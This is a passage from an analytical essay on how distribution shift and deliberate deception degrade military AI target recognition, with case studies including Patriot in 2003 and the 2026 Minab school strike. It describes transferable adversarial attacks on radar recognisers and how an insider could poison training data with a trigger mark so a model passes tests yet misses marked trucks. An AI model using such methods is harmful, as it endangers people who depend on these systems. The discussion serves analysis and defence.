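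If the reviewer knew that the recogniser was right only 25% of the time from this angle, the combined odds would be 1 to 12, or 8%, and the reviewer would reject the identification. Both calculations assume that the reviewer and the recogniser err independently. If the same camouflage causes both to err, a second look adds less. A reviewer therefore needs to know how accurate the system is under the present conditions, but often nobody has measured this.

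Reviewers can add more when they have information that the recogniser lacks, such as data from another sensor or knowledge of the site. Looking at the image before seeing the recogniser's label might also keep their judgement independent. An Air Force officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* favours narrow uses of AI, in which operators have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like. That condition is easier to meet for a photograph of a missile launcher than for a blurred radar image or a score based on a man's phone records.

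Checking also takes time. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that a US Air Force initiative aims to use AI to hit 1,000 targets an hour. At 20 seconds per target, the time one officer said he spent on each person marked by Lavender, six reviewers working without a break could keep up. At five minutes per target, it would take more than 80.

People can also trust a system too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. Needless warnings could lead people to switch off a monitor too. In the first row of the table above, the recogniser's label is correct for 605 of the 1,250 flagged inputs, so an analyst who checks them all will find nothing wrong in almost half.

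## Shift caused by an opponent

Strategic shift is distribution shift that an opponent causes on purpose. Snow lowers a recogniser's accuracy by accident, but an opponent can look for the conditions in which it does worst and then create them. Strategic shift can take any form that natural shift takes. For example, a metal cage over a turret changes the inputs, and an unfamiliar kind of decoy is a new-class input.

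An opponent can cause it in three ways:

- Ordinary deception physically changes what the sensor receives, through camouflage, decoys or altered outlines. It requires no knowledge of the model.
- Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has optimised by calculation to make a model err, often with changes too small for a person to notice.
- Data poisoning corrupts the training data, so that the model learns a rule that suits the opponent.

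### The worst case an opponent can afford

Average accuracy matters much less against an opponent who can choose the inputs. Suppose one recogniser finds 99% of trucks in each of nine paint schemes but 10% in a tenth, while another finds 80% in all ten. If crews pick their paint at random, the first finds 90.1% of trucks and is the better choice. If the enemy learns of the weakness and repaints every truck in the tenth scheme, the first finds 10% and the second still finds 80%.

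The relevant quantity is accuracy under the worst change that the opponent can afford. Let $C(x)$ be all the versions of an image $x$ that the opponent could bring about at an acceptable cost, including $x$ itself. Then

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x')=y \text{ for every } x' \in C(x)\right]$$

Under $A_{\text{worst}}$, an object counts as correctly labelled only if no change within the opponent's budget would make the model mislabel it. This resembles training for the worst case within a chosen distance of the training data, except that the distance depends on the opponent's budget, which the developer has to guess. $A_{\text{worst}}$ is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the opponent finds a successful change whenever one exists. Real opponents know little about the model and often have to experiment, so accuracy in the field is usually higher.

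### How disguise lowers recall

A model's recall can fall sharply as disguise spreads, even though the model stays the same. Take a recogniser that finds 90% of plain vehicles and 40% of disguised ones. If a share $s$ of the vehicles is disguised, its overall recall is

$$0.9\,(1-s) + 0.4\,s = 0.9 - 0.5\,s$$

With 10% of vehicles disguised, recall is 85%. With 80% disguised, it is 50%.

The share can rise without anyone painting another vehicle. Suppose the army destroys every vehicle that the recogniser finds, and the enemy brings up no replacements:

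| Round of strikes | Plain vehicles | Disguised vehicles | Share disguised | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 100 | 10% | 85% |
| Second | 90 | 60 | 40% | 70% |
| Third | 9 | 36 | 80% | 50% |

The strikes remove plain vehicles faster than disguised ones, so the recogniser's success makes the remaining vehicles harder to find. Nobody intends this change, so it is not strategic shift as defined above. It can easily lead to strategic shift, though, because crews notice which vehicles survive and copy their disguises.

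Disguise makes the estimate of the target share from the number of alarms too low, whereas snow made it too high. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 objects are enemy vehicles and the false-positive rate is 5%. At 85% recall there are 1,300 alarms, which gives the correct estimate of 10%. If disguise reduces recall to 50%, there are only 950 alarms, and an estimate that still assumes 85% recall drops to 5.6%, although the number of vehicles hasn't changed.

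### Deception without any knowledge of the model

In *Four Battlegrounds*, the former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre describes how a group of Marines got past a robot designed to detect people. The robot was part of Squad X, a DARPA programme to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings. According to Business Insider, the DARPA team spent six days training the robot with the Marines. Eight Marines then placed it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked holding branches from a fir tree. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* says the Marines needed only a day to work out how to beat it.

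There was little natural shift because the Marines approaching the robot had helped to train it. Without studying the model or calculating anything, they guessed that it had learned what walking people look like, and changed their appearance or movement so that they no longer looked that way. The story is an anecdote about one prototype and includes no detection rate for comparison. A soldier under fire is unlikely to somersault for 300 metres, but the cardboard box is more worrying because it costs almost nothing.

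The same idea works for larger objects. In 2023, photographs showed Russian military aircraft with tyres laid on their wings. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East, as saying in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. She gave no figures. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

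Disguises such as tyres hide real targets and lower recall, while decoys such as outlines add false targets and lower precision. Suppose an area holds 100 real trucks and 300 decoys, and a recogniser raises alarms for 90 of the trucks and half of the decoys. Then 150 of its 240 alarms are false, and its precision is 37.5%. A US-made Hornet attack drone reportedly costs $6,000, so an army that sends one at each alarm spends $900,000 on decoys.

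Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, point out that military units have used organised camouflage for hundreds if not thousands of years. They object to quoting a recogniser's "success rate" from limited experiments as if it applied to an enemy who is trying to deceive the recogniser.

### Inputs optimised against a model

An opponent who has a similar model can search for errors by calculation. An attacker leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the training penalty $\ell$:

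$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel } i$$

This is the worst case described above, with the opponent limited to changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, a small amount called the perturbation budget.

Small changes to each pixel can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose the gap between two class scores is a weighted sum of 4,096 pixels, with weights of equal size. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that narrows the gap, all 4,096 effects add up. If the directions are random, most effects cancel, and their typical total is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ times the effect of one pixel. The attacker's changes thus shift the gap 64 times as much as random changes of the same size typically do. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum,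 but the same reasoning helps explain why they withstand random noise and still fail against an attack.

An army is unlikely to have its enemy's recogniser or the real radar images used to train it, but it knows its own vehicles very well and can simulate how they look to the enemy's radar. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, tested how well an attack based on such simulations would work. They used SAMPLE's 1,345 pairs of real and simulated radar images. They trained the eleven networks to be attacked on the real images, and gave the attacker a separate network trained only on the simulated ones. The attacker used it to calculate changes to each simulated image, and the researchers added those changes to the matching real image. No pixel could change by more than about 6% of the brightness scale.

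The table shows how often the victim models then mislabelled the real images. The attacker's network is a ResNet-18, a small and common image network, in every row except the one for noise.

| What the attacker has | Real images mislabelled |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise of the same strength) | under 0.2% |
| Simulated images, basic method | 25.0% |
| Simulated images, improved method | 47.4% |
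| The victims' real training images, basic method | 51.9% |
| The victim network itself, basic method | 99.6% |

The improved method changes the attacker's network so that its errors carry over better to other networks. It made simulated images almost as useful to the attacker as real ones. The last row covers only one victim, but it shows how much an enemy might gain by capturing a drone with its software intact.

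Under the improved attack, the victim networks' error rates ranged from 29% for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, to 68% for a version of ConvNeXt. The attacker doesn't need a good recogniser. When Peng and colleagues added noise to the simulated training images, the attacker's network became much better at recognising real vehicles, with 91% accuracy, but it fooled the victims only 18% of the time. The version that fooled them most often, 45% of the time in this comparison, recognised real vehicles only 47% of the time.

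These results come from edited image files, and an army can't edit the pixels inside its enemy's radar. It would have to alter the echoes, either with a jamming device or by changing the vehicle. Peng and colleagues simulated something closer to this by adding three artificial bright echoes to each of 100 images. With the improved method, the four attacked models mislabelled 35% of the images on average. That test was also digital, and the attacker again had a simulated image from the same angle as each real one. A truck crew rarely knows the radar's viewing angle in advance.

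The experiment may also understate the danger because the victim networks had trained on the same real images that the attack altered, which is why almost all of them scored 100% without an attack. Networks usually have lower confidence on new images, so smaller changes might be enough to cause errors.

Developers can make a network more resistant to attack by training it on attacked images, but this can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports this tradeoff in two networks trained on small photographs. Robey also treats resistance to attack and resistance to natural shift as separate problems, with separate algorithms.

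### Disguise in Ukraine

The main field evidence comes from Ukraine and consists of statements and photographs rather than measurements. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open.

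His figure fits the example above, in which recall falls below 50% once more than 80% of vehicles are disguised. It is also somewhat more credible because a manufacturer volunteered it even though it was unflattering. But he cited no test to support it, and it is unclear whether the missed half includes vehicles so well hidden that a human pilot would miss them too, since much of the camouflage was probably meant to fool people.

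Other accounts are more favourable to the software. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found and struck"), quotes a speaker who says that the AI can pick out a target a kilometre away that its user may not see. VPK.name's *«Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ»*, a Russian text based on a report by the British outlet Forces News, says that modern networks can recognise vehicles under nets or partly hidden in bushes. Both claims could be true alongside Matviyuk's, because a recogniser might find some vehicles that people miss and still miss more than half of the total.

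In spring 2026, Ukraine began using Hornet drones against supply trucks far behind the front. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes the Janes weapons expert Nick Brown as saying that the Hornet's system trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. By early June, photographs showed Russian trucks covered in bold black-and-white stripes, a disguise aimed specifically at software. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution".

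That explanation is sound, but it doesn't include a measurement of the effect. The Belgian robotics expert Geert De Cubber was more careful, telling RFE/RL that the patterns would affect the detector if its training data did not contain them. A recogniser that relies mostly on a truck's outline might hardly be affected, while one that has learned to rely on green paint and the "Z" symbol could fail badly. The spread of the stripes is weak evidence that they work, because paint is cheap enough to use without proof.

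### What disguise costs

Deception has costs that limit how far an opponent will take it. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) points out that stripes make a truck easier for a human pilot to spot, and that they do nothing against a thermal camera. Whether they pay depends on the mix of drones. Suppose stripes reduce the chance that a recogniser finds a truck from 90% to 40%, but raise the chance that a human pilot finds it from 50% to 70%. If a share $a$ of the drones relies on recognisers, stripes help the truck when

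$$0.5\,a > 0.2\,(1-a)$$

which means when $a$ is above 29%. The Economist, in an article summarised by УНІАН's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру"*, says that people still steer most combat drones remotely. On these invented numbers, stripes might still make sense on a road where Hornets do most of the hunting but not near the front line.

Even long use may not settle whether a disguise works. Britain painted ships in "dazzle" patterns during the First World War to make their course harder to judge. According to Fast Company, a 1918 Admiralty analysis found that submarines attacked painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and unpainted ships on 1.12%. Of the ships hit by torpedoes, 43% of the painted ones sank, compared with 54% of the unpainted ones. If the same share of attacks hit in both groups, painted and unpainted ships sank on about the same share of sailings.

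### Whether people see through it

Nets, smoke and good decoys can fool a pilot too, so an army that gave up recognisers could still be deceived. But the Marines' box and the striped trucks fool software with tricks that a person would notice at once. Jatho and Kroll add that people handle distorted images, such as those from a dirty lens or a poor video link, far better than models do.

The Ukrainian defence technology organisation Brave1 told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. Human authorisation protects better against decoys than against disguise. The Hornet reportedly attacks an object without further guidance once an operator has selected it, so one person can oversee several drones. The software may have flagged the object first. An operator who looks at a flagged decoy may recognise it as a painted outline, but if the software fails to flag a striped truck, an operator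 busy with other drones may never look at it.

A second sensor can help, because paint that confuses a camera doesn't change the engine heat that a thermal sensor detects. Jatho and Kroll accept that several sensors make deception harder, but warn that each additional one also gives the opponent more inputs to manipulate. Much depends on how the system combines them. If both the camera and the thermal sensor must indicate a truck, the opponent can hide one by fooling either sensor. If either indication is enough, the opponent must fool both sensors to hide a truck, but only one to make a decoy work.

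### Whether retraining can keep pace

Retraining the recogniser on examples of a disguise may be the best response to it. Humphreys describes a cycle in which developers retrain on thousands of images of painted vehicles and the enemy then changes the paint. Aktuálně.cz's *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry?* reports that analysts expect this cycle to continue without giving either side a lasting advantage.

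A cycle with no final winner can still favour one side. Suppose the enemy changes its paint every $R$ days, and the army needs $L$ days to collect images, label them, retrain and update its drones. If the recogniser finds 40% of vehicles before each update and 90% after it, and $L$ is no longer than $R$, average recall is

$$0.9 - 0.5\,\frac{L}{R}$$

Average recall depends on how quickly an army updates its model relative to how often the enemy repaints. An army that needs a week to update averages 77.5% recall against an enemy that repaints every four weeks. If the enemy repaints every week, the update always arrives too late, and recall stays at 40%.

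Public accounts give little idea of how quickly each side adapts. On 7 June 2026, five days after a post on X described the mass painting of Russian vehicles, Brave1 wrote that Ukraine was "adapting even faster", as quoted in Darik News' *Русия използва камуфлаж от Първата световна война срещу украинските дронове*. Brave1 has an interest in saying so, and it declined to give RFE/RL any specifics. RFE/RL suggests that the Russian patterns may already be evolving, because a truck with swirls appeared after the zebra stripes. But Fast Company describes both angular bands and rounded blotches in the same set of new photographs, so Russian crews may have tried several designs at once, without responding to any retraining.

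Ukraine and its partners are investing in data for retraining. According to VPK.name, Britain put £500,000 into a Ukrainian defence AI centre in March 2026, meant to speed up the use of front-line footage to update drones. It also reports 228 years of video, or about two million hours, from the front in 2024 alone. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war.

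The size of these archives is of limited help against striped trucks, because footage from 2024 contains none. Developers need pictures of the new disguise, but a recogniser that misses disguised vehicles is a poor tool for collecting them, so human pilots and other sensors have to find the first few hundred. According to The Economist's article, models will learn to recognise striped trucks once these are common enough to appear in the training data. A pattern on a handful of valuable vehicles could therefore work for much longer than one on every truck.

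Training a model to see through one disguise does not necessarily help it with the next. Jatho and Kroll note that models trained on a particular image distortion can match people on that distortion without improving on others. Training on many patterns might help more, as randomised settings did for recognisers trained on simulated radar images, but the enemy can look for a pattern outside the range used in training.

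The enemy will find it hard to improve a disguise step by step, because a truck crew can't see the recogniser's score and learns only which trucks get hit. A drop in detection from 90% to 40% would show up after a few dozen attacks, but a drop from 90% to 80% could easily go unnoticed among differences in weather, roads and luck. This is easier if the enemy has captured the software or built a good substitute, as Peng and colleagues did.

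### Corrupted training data

Retraining on front-line footage also lets the opponent influence what the model learns. An opponent that expects drones to film a road can park decoys along it. If labellers mistake the decoys for trucks, the model learns to raise alarms for them. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because the held-out footage contains the same mislabelled decoys.

Someone with access to the dataset, perhaps through a labelling contractor, could do more precise damage. They could add pictures of military trucks that carry an unusual mark and label them "civilian". The retrained model would work normally on unmarked trucks and pass its tests, but it could miss any truck with the mark. The reports on striped trucks describe disguise, not this kind of poisoning, so for now poisoning is a vulnerability rather than an explanation for known errors. Armies can reduce the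 risk by recording each image's source, having two people label it independently, and testing on images the enemy could not have staged.

Even retraining on data the enemy hasn't tampered with can produce a rule that the enemy can exploit. If every striped vehicle in the new footage is a military truck, stripes become a shortcut for "military". The enemy could then leave its own trucks plain and paint stripes on wrecks or civilian lorries. According to RFE/RL, Ukraine's drones have struck trucks on roads that civilian and military vehicles share. De Cubber warned about mistaking civilian vehicles for military ones, the opposite problem to disguise, and said that a recogniser trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses. A recogniser with broader criteria for military trucks is harder to fool with paint but more likely to select a civilian lorry.

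## Which real failures were caused by shift

Experiments show that distribution shift lowers a recogniser's accuracy. Showing that it caused a particular failure in war is harder, because armies also hit the wrong target through old intelligence, hasty orders, badly written rules and faulty equipment. To blame shift, an investigator needs evidence of three things:

- A learned model made the error, rather than a person, a database or a rule written by an engineer.
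- The input differed from the model's training data in some identifiable way.
- The same model does better on inputs like those it trained on.

Without the last of these, an investigator could blame shift for a model that was poor to begin with. Maven's early detections in Somalia would not pass this test, because they were reportedly wrong more than half the time even though the models had trained on footage from that country.

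Even a model that meets all three conditions might have made a given error anyway. Suppose it errs on a share $e_P$ of familiar inputs and a larger share $e_Q$ of field inputs. If the field objects are no harder apart from the shift, the model would have got at most a share $e_P$ of them wrong in any case. The share of field errors due to shift is therefore at least

$$1 - \frac{e_P}{e_Q}$$

Shaya's radar network fell from 96.8% accuracy in its training scenes to 22.8% in new ones, so shift explains at least 96% of its errors in the new scenes. Maven was reportedly 70% accurate in Afghanistan and 30% accurate in the Philippines, so shift explains at least 57% of its errors in the Philippines. An investigator looking at one misidentified ship there could say little more than that shift probably caused the error.

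### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. In the 2003 Iraq war, its software classified objects in the air by rules that engineers had written, so its errors were not failures of a learned model. They still show how a system can fail when conditions differ from those its designers expected.

The battery that shot down a British Tornado on 23 March was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the jet began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found these criteria very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from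 Iraq.

The jet's identification transponder also did not reply, probably because of a power failure. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board judged that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

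On 2 April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war in Iraq, where Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

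Those numbers resemble label shift. Suppose the rules flagged every missile and also one friendly sortie in 10,000, which would produce about four false alarms over the course of the war. Those false alarms would be less than 1% of everything flagged if there had been 900 missiles, but they are about 31% with nine.

Engineers can't retrain a hand-written rule, but they can apply similar remedies by fitting its criteria to the theatre and testing them on the mix of objects crews will see there. Testing helps only if somebody acts on the results. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

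### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. Several who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) were directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

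According to them, the school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US record still classed the site as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

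Staff may also have had more direct warnings. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for the sake of "expediency" (relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

The pace made checking harder. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and people involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also reduced the civilian-harm team at Centcom, the US command for the Middle East, from ten people to one. Nobody from a civilian-harm team reviewed the site, though it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

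A UN fact-finding mission describes the intelligence somewhat differently. According to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the United States relied on inadequately verified information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission also criticised the failure to update the targeting intelligence, so both errors may have contributed. It called the conduct reckless, but the US State Department rejects its findings.

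Sources disagree about the number of dead:

- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.
- Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The New Arab attributes a higher toll to the same media, with 168 children and 14 teachers.
- Minab's prosecutor later counted 156, including 120 pupils, according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*. The UN mission counted at least 178 dead in two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which also leaves 156 for Minab.
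- Roth, in *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing*, gives at least 175.

The Pentagon had not published the report of its inquiry by late November, according to the Arabic-language news agency Wattan's summary of an article in The Atlantic. Lawmakers quoted by Egypt Independent in July said investigators had reportedly submitted it in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defence secretary meant to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

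### The disputed role of AI at Minab

Nothing published shows that a learned model made the error. The wrong classification entered Maven along with other potential targets, and the school became a recommended target for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

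In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave an opposing account, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They say the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had built up over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

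In both accounts, people failed to correct the record. The accounts differ on whether trust in Maven then weakened the later checks. The officials in the September account are better placed to know because they worked on the inquiry, but they are anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare their claims with the system's logs. Palantir has a commercial interest in its denial.

If the reported alerts appeared in Maven, the software did give some warning and staff overrode it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were waiting for Maven to warn them. If the alerts were in a different program, both accounts could be true.

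Maven's AI might also have influenced the choice of target without misidentifying anything. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If a model ranked the school highly because it was recorded as a Guard naval facility, the ranking may have been reasonable for such a facility. The New Indian Express concludes that published accounts do not show that AI chose to attack the school on its own.

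### A stale record and a model that fails to generalise

When a model fails to generalise, its input contains the evidence but its output is wrong. A tank in the snow is still visible in the picture, and a better-trained recogniser could find it. With a stale record, the evidence is missing from the input. If software receives only the words "Revolutionary Guard facility", no amount of training will let it detect a football pitch at the site. Somebody has to correct the record or supply a recent image.

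Outdated records and concept shift can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a ranking model learned from fresh records, when nearly every site recorded as military was military. As the records age, more of these entries are wrong, which fits the formula for concept shift. One way to separate the causes is to replace the model with a lookup table that returns whatever the database contains. If the error remains, learning did not cause it. If the published account is correct, a lookup table would also have listed the school as a military site.

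Both failures come from using old data as a substitute for the present. Suppose that each site on a target list has a 0.5% chance per year of changing to civilian use. After $n$ years without an update, the share of records that are still right is

$$(1-0.005)^n$$

or about 95% after ten years. In a list of 1,000 such records, about 49 would be wrong, and a faster system for planning strikes would simply reach those 49 sooner.

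More checks help little if they rely on the same data. Three reviewers who each catch 80% of mistakes using independent sources will together miss only one mistake in 125, but if all three consult the same stale record, they will miss every mistake in it. Something like this may have happened at Minab, since The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high from one stage of review to the next.

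A learned model could help find stale records, for example by searching recent satellite images for playgrounds. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence, and has already caught some anomalies with them. But a model that recognises schools can itself be affected by distribution shift. If it was trained mostly on images of schools in other countries, it might miss a school in a converted barracks, and an analyst might take the lack of a detection as confirmation that the target was military.

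### What a full investigation can establish

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators used the car's logs to reconstruct what the software had done, though even a public investigation like this may still leave much open.

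| Seconds before impact | Software's output |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and labels it a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to "other" |
| 4.2 | Changes it back to "vehicle", then alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Labels it a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" |
| 1.2 | Labels it a bicycle in the car's path, but holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |

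Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it failed to predict in time that Herzberg was crossing in front of the car. Engineers had added the one-second pause to prevent needless braking. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture.

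It is unclear whether the Uber case passes the test for shift. A classifier facing an unfamiliar object might change its labels as this one did. But the NTSB also found that Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing. That was an assumption by engineers, like the Patriot's criteria, and it could have caused the failure even with a perfect classifier. The NTSB's findings do not establish how many people pushing bicycles at night were in the training data.

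After the crash, Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software. The NTSB reports that this version identified the pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking soon afterwards. The sensors had therefore captured enough information, but the replay doesn't prove that shift was the cause, because Uber had changed several parts of the software at once.

To settle the question, an investigator would need an inventory of the training data and a working copy of the original model. They could then run the model on matched scenes of a person pushing a bicycle, at a marked crossing and away from one, by day and at night. If it did well on scenes common in its training data and badly on rare ones, that would be good evidence of shift. The case for shift would be strong if adding the rare scenes to the training data, and changing nothing else, fixed the error.

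### What secrecy leaves unknown

No armed force is known to have published comparable evidence about a failure of a learned targeting system in war. The Air Force recogniser that was right 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence comes close to passing the test, but it was an experiment and nobody has released the data. The reported figures for Maven are overall accuracy rates and can't be linked to a particular strike. Lavender's errors, as Israeli officers described them, came at least partly from loose labels and from phones changing hands, though the army disputes that such a system existed.

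For Minab, the missing evidence includes what Maven displayed about the school, which models (if any) ranked it, and what images the reviewers saw. It is also unclear whether Centcom carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder quotes a former senior intelligence official who considered it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign. Even the number of munitions that hit the school was unknown in July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

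Publishing the Pentagon's report might not answer these questions. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline has no effect while officials say the work is unfinished, and giving the report to the committee would not make it public. The Army's inquiry into an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait is nearly 400 pages long, but CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted document that the Army has not made public. If the Minab report is similar, it may describe staff mistakes without revealing how the software worked.

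Because so little is published, the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that shift is harmless. Suppose that shift has caused ten serious failures in war, and that each had a 2% chance of leading to an inquiry that identified the cause and published the evidence. The chance of seeing no confirmed case would be $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. Someone who had considered ten failures and none equally likely should then lower the probability of ten only from 50% to 45%. If each failure had a 50% chance of public confirmation, the chance of seeing no confirmed case would be about one in a thousand, and the lack of one would be strong evidence that the ten failures had not happened.

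Secrecy isn't evidence that such failures did happen, either. Experiments measure wrong labels, but a wrong label leads to a death only if the operator, the commander and any other checks fail to stop it. Commanders may also use these systems only in conditions where they work well. Shift could have caused no deaths or many, and an army that keeps its logs and training data could find out for its own strikes, even if it never told anyone else.

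## Whether the risk of shift justifies limits on use

Because no armed force has published a confirmed case, people who want to limit learned targeting systems can't point to a record of past disasters caused by shift. Their case depends on what testing can establish. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. Evidence that a system works comes from particular conditions, meaning certain places, seasons, sensors and vehicles.
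2. War will differ from those conditions, partly because the enemy will make it differ.
3. Tests under one set of conditions put no upper limit on the error rate under another.
4. The law of war requires attackers to foresee the effects of an attack and to limit them.
5. Armies should therefore use these systems only in conditions they have tested, or not use them at all.

The claims about where evidence comes from and how war differs are hardly controversial. The Pentagon accepted both in 2012, in the first version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive listed decoys, other enemy countermeasures and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the reasons a weapon might hit something its operators did not intend. The dispute is mainly about what tests can show and what the law demands.

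### How many trials it would take

Suppose a developer runs 300 independent trials in one condition, say unpainted trucks on summer grass, and the recogniser makes no mistakes. If its true error rate there is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

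If a system makes no errors in 300 independent trials under one condition, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate in that condition is below about 1%. If the system may encounter five kinds of scene, four radar angles, four kinds of weather and three disguises, there are $5 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 = 240$ conditions, and the same assurance for each one takes 72,000 trials. The trials have to be independent, so 300 video frames of one truck from one flight don't count as 300 trials.

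A truck crew can invent a fourth disguise in an afternoon, but covering it in the tests adds 80 conditions and 24,000 trials. Until testers run those trials, the upper limit on the error rate in those conditions is 100%.

One way for a developer to reduce the amount of testing is to draw 300 trials at random from the mix of conditions expected in the field. A run with no errors then shows that the *average* error rate is below 1%, however many conditions there are. But someone has to know the mix, and a low average can hide complete failure in one condition. If there are 240 equally common conditions and the recogniser always fails in one of them, there is a 29% chance that none of the 300 trials falls in that condition. An enemy who discovers the weakness can then make that condition the usual one.

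Another way is to look only for large failures. Ten trials without a mistake put the error rate below about 26%. That is a loose bound, but the worst losses in the experiments were far larger, such as the fall to 22.8% accuracy when Shaya's radar network was tested on new scenes. Ten trials in each of the 240 conditions, only 2,400 in total, would almost certainly have exposed a failure that large.

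Developers can also test a subset of conditions in which every pair of settings, such as snow and a steep angle, occurs together at least once. Twenty conditions are enough here, or 6,000 trials at 300 per condition. This would catch a failure caused by two settings together but could miss one that requires three.

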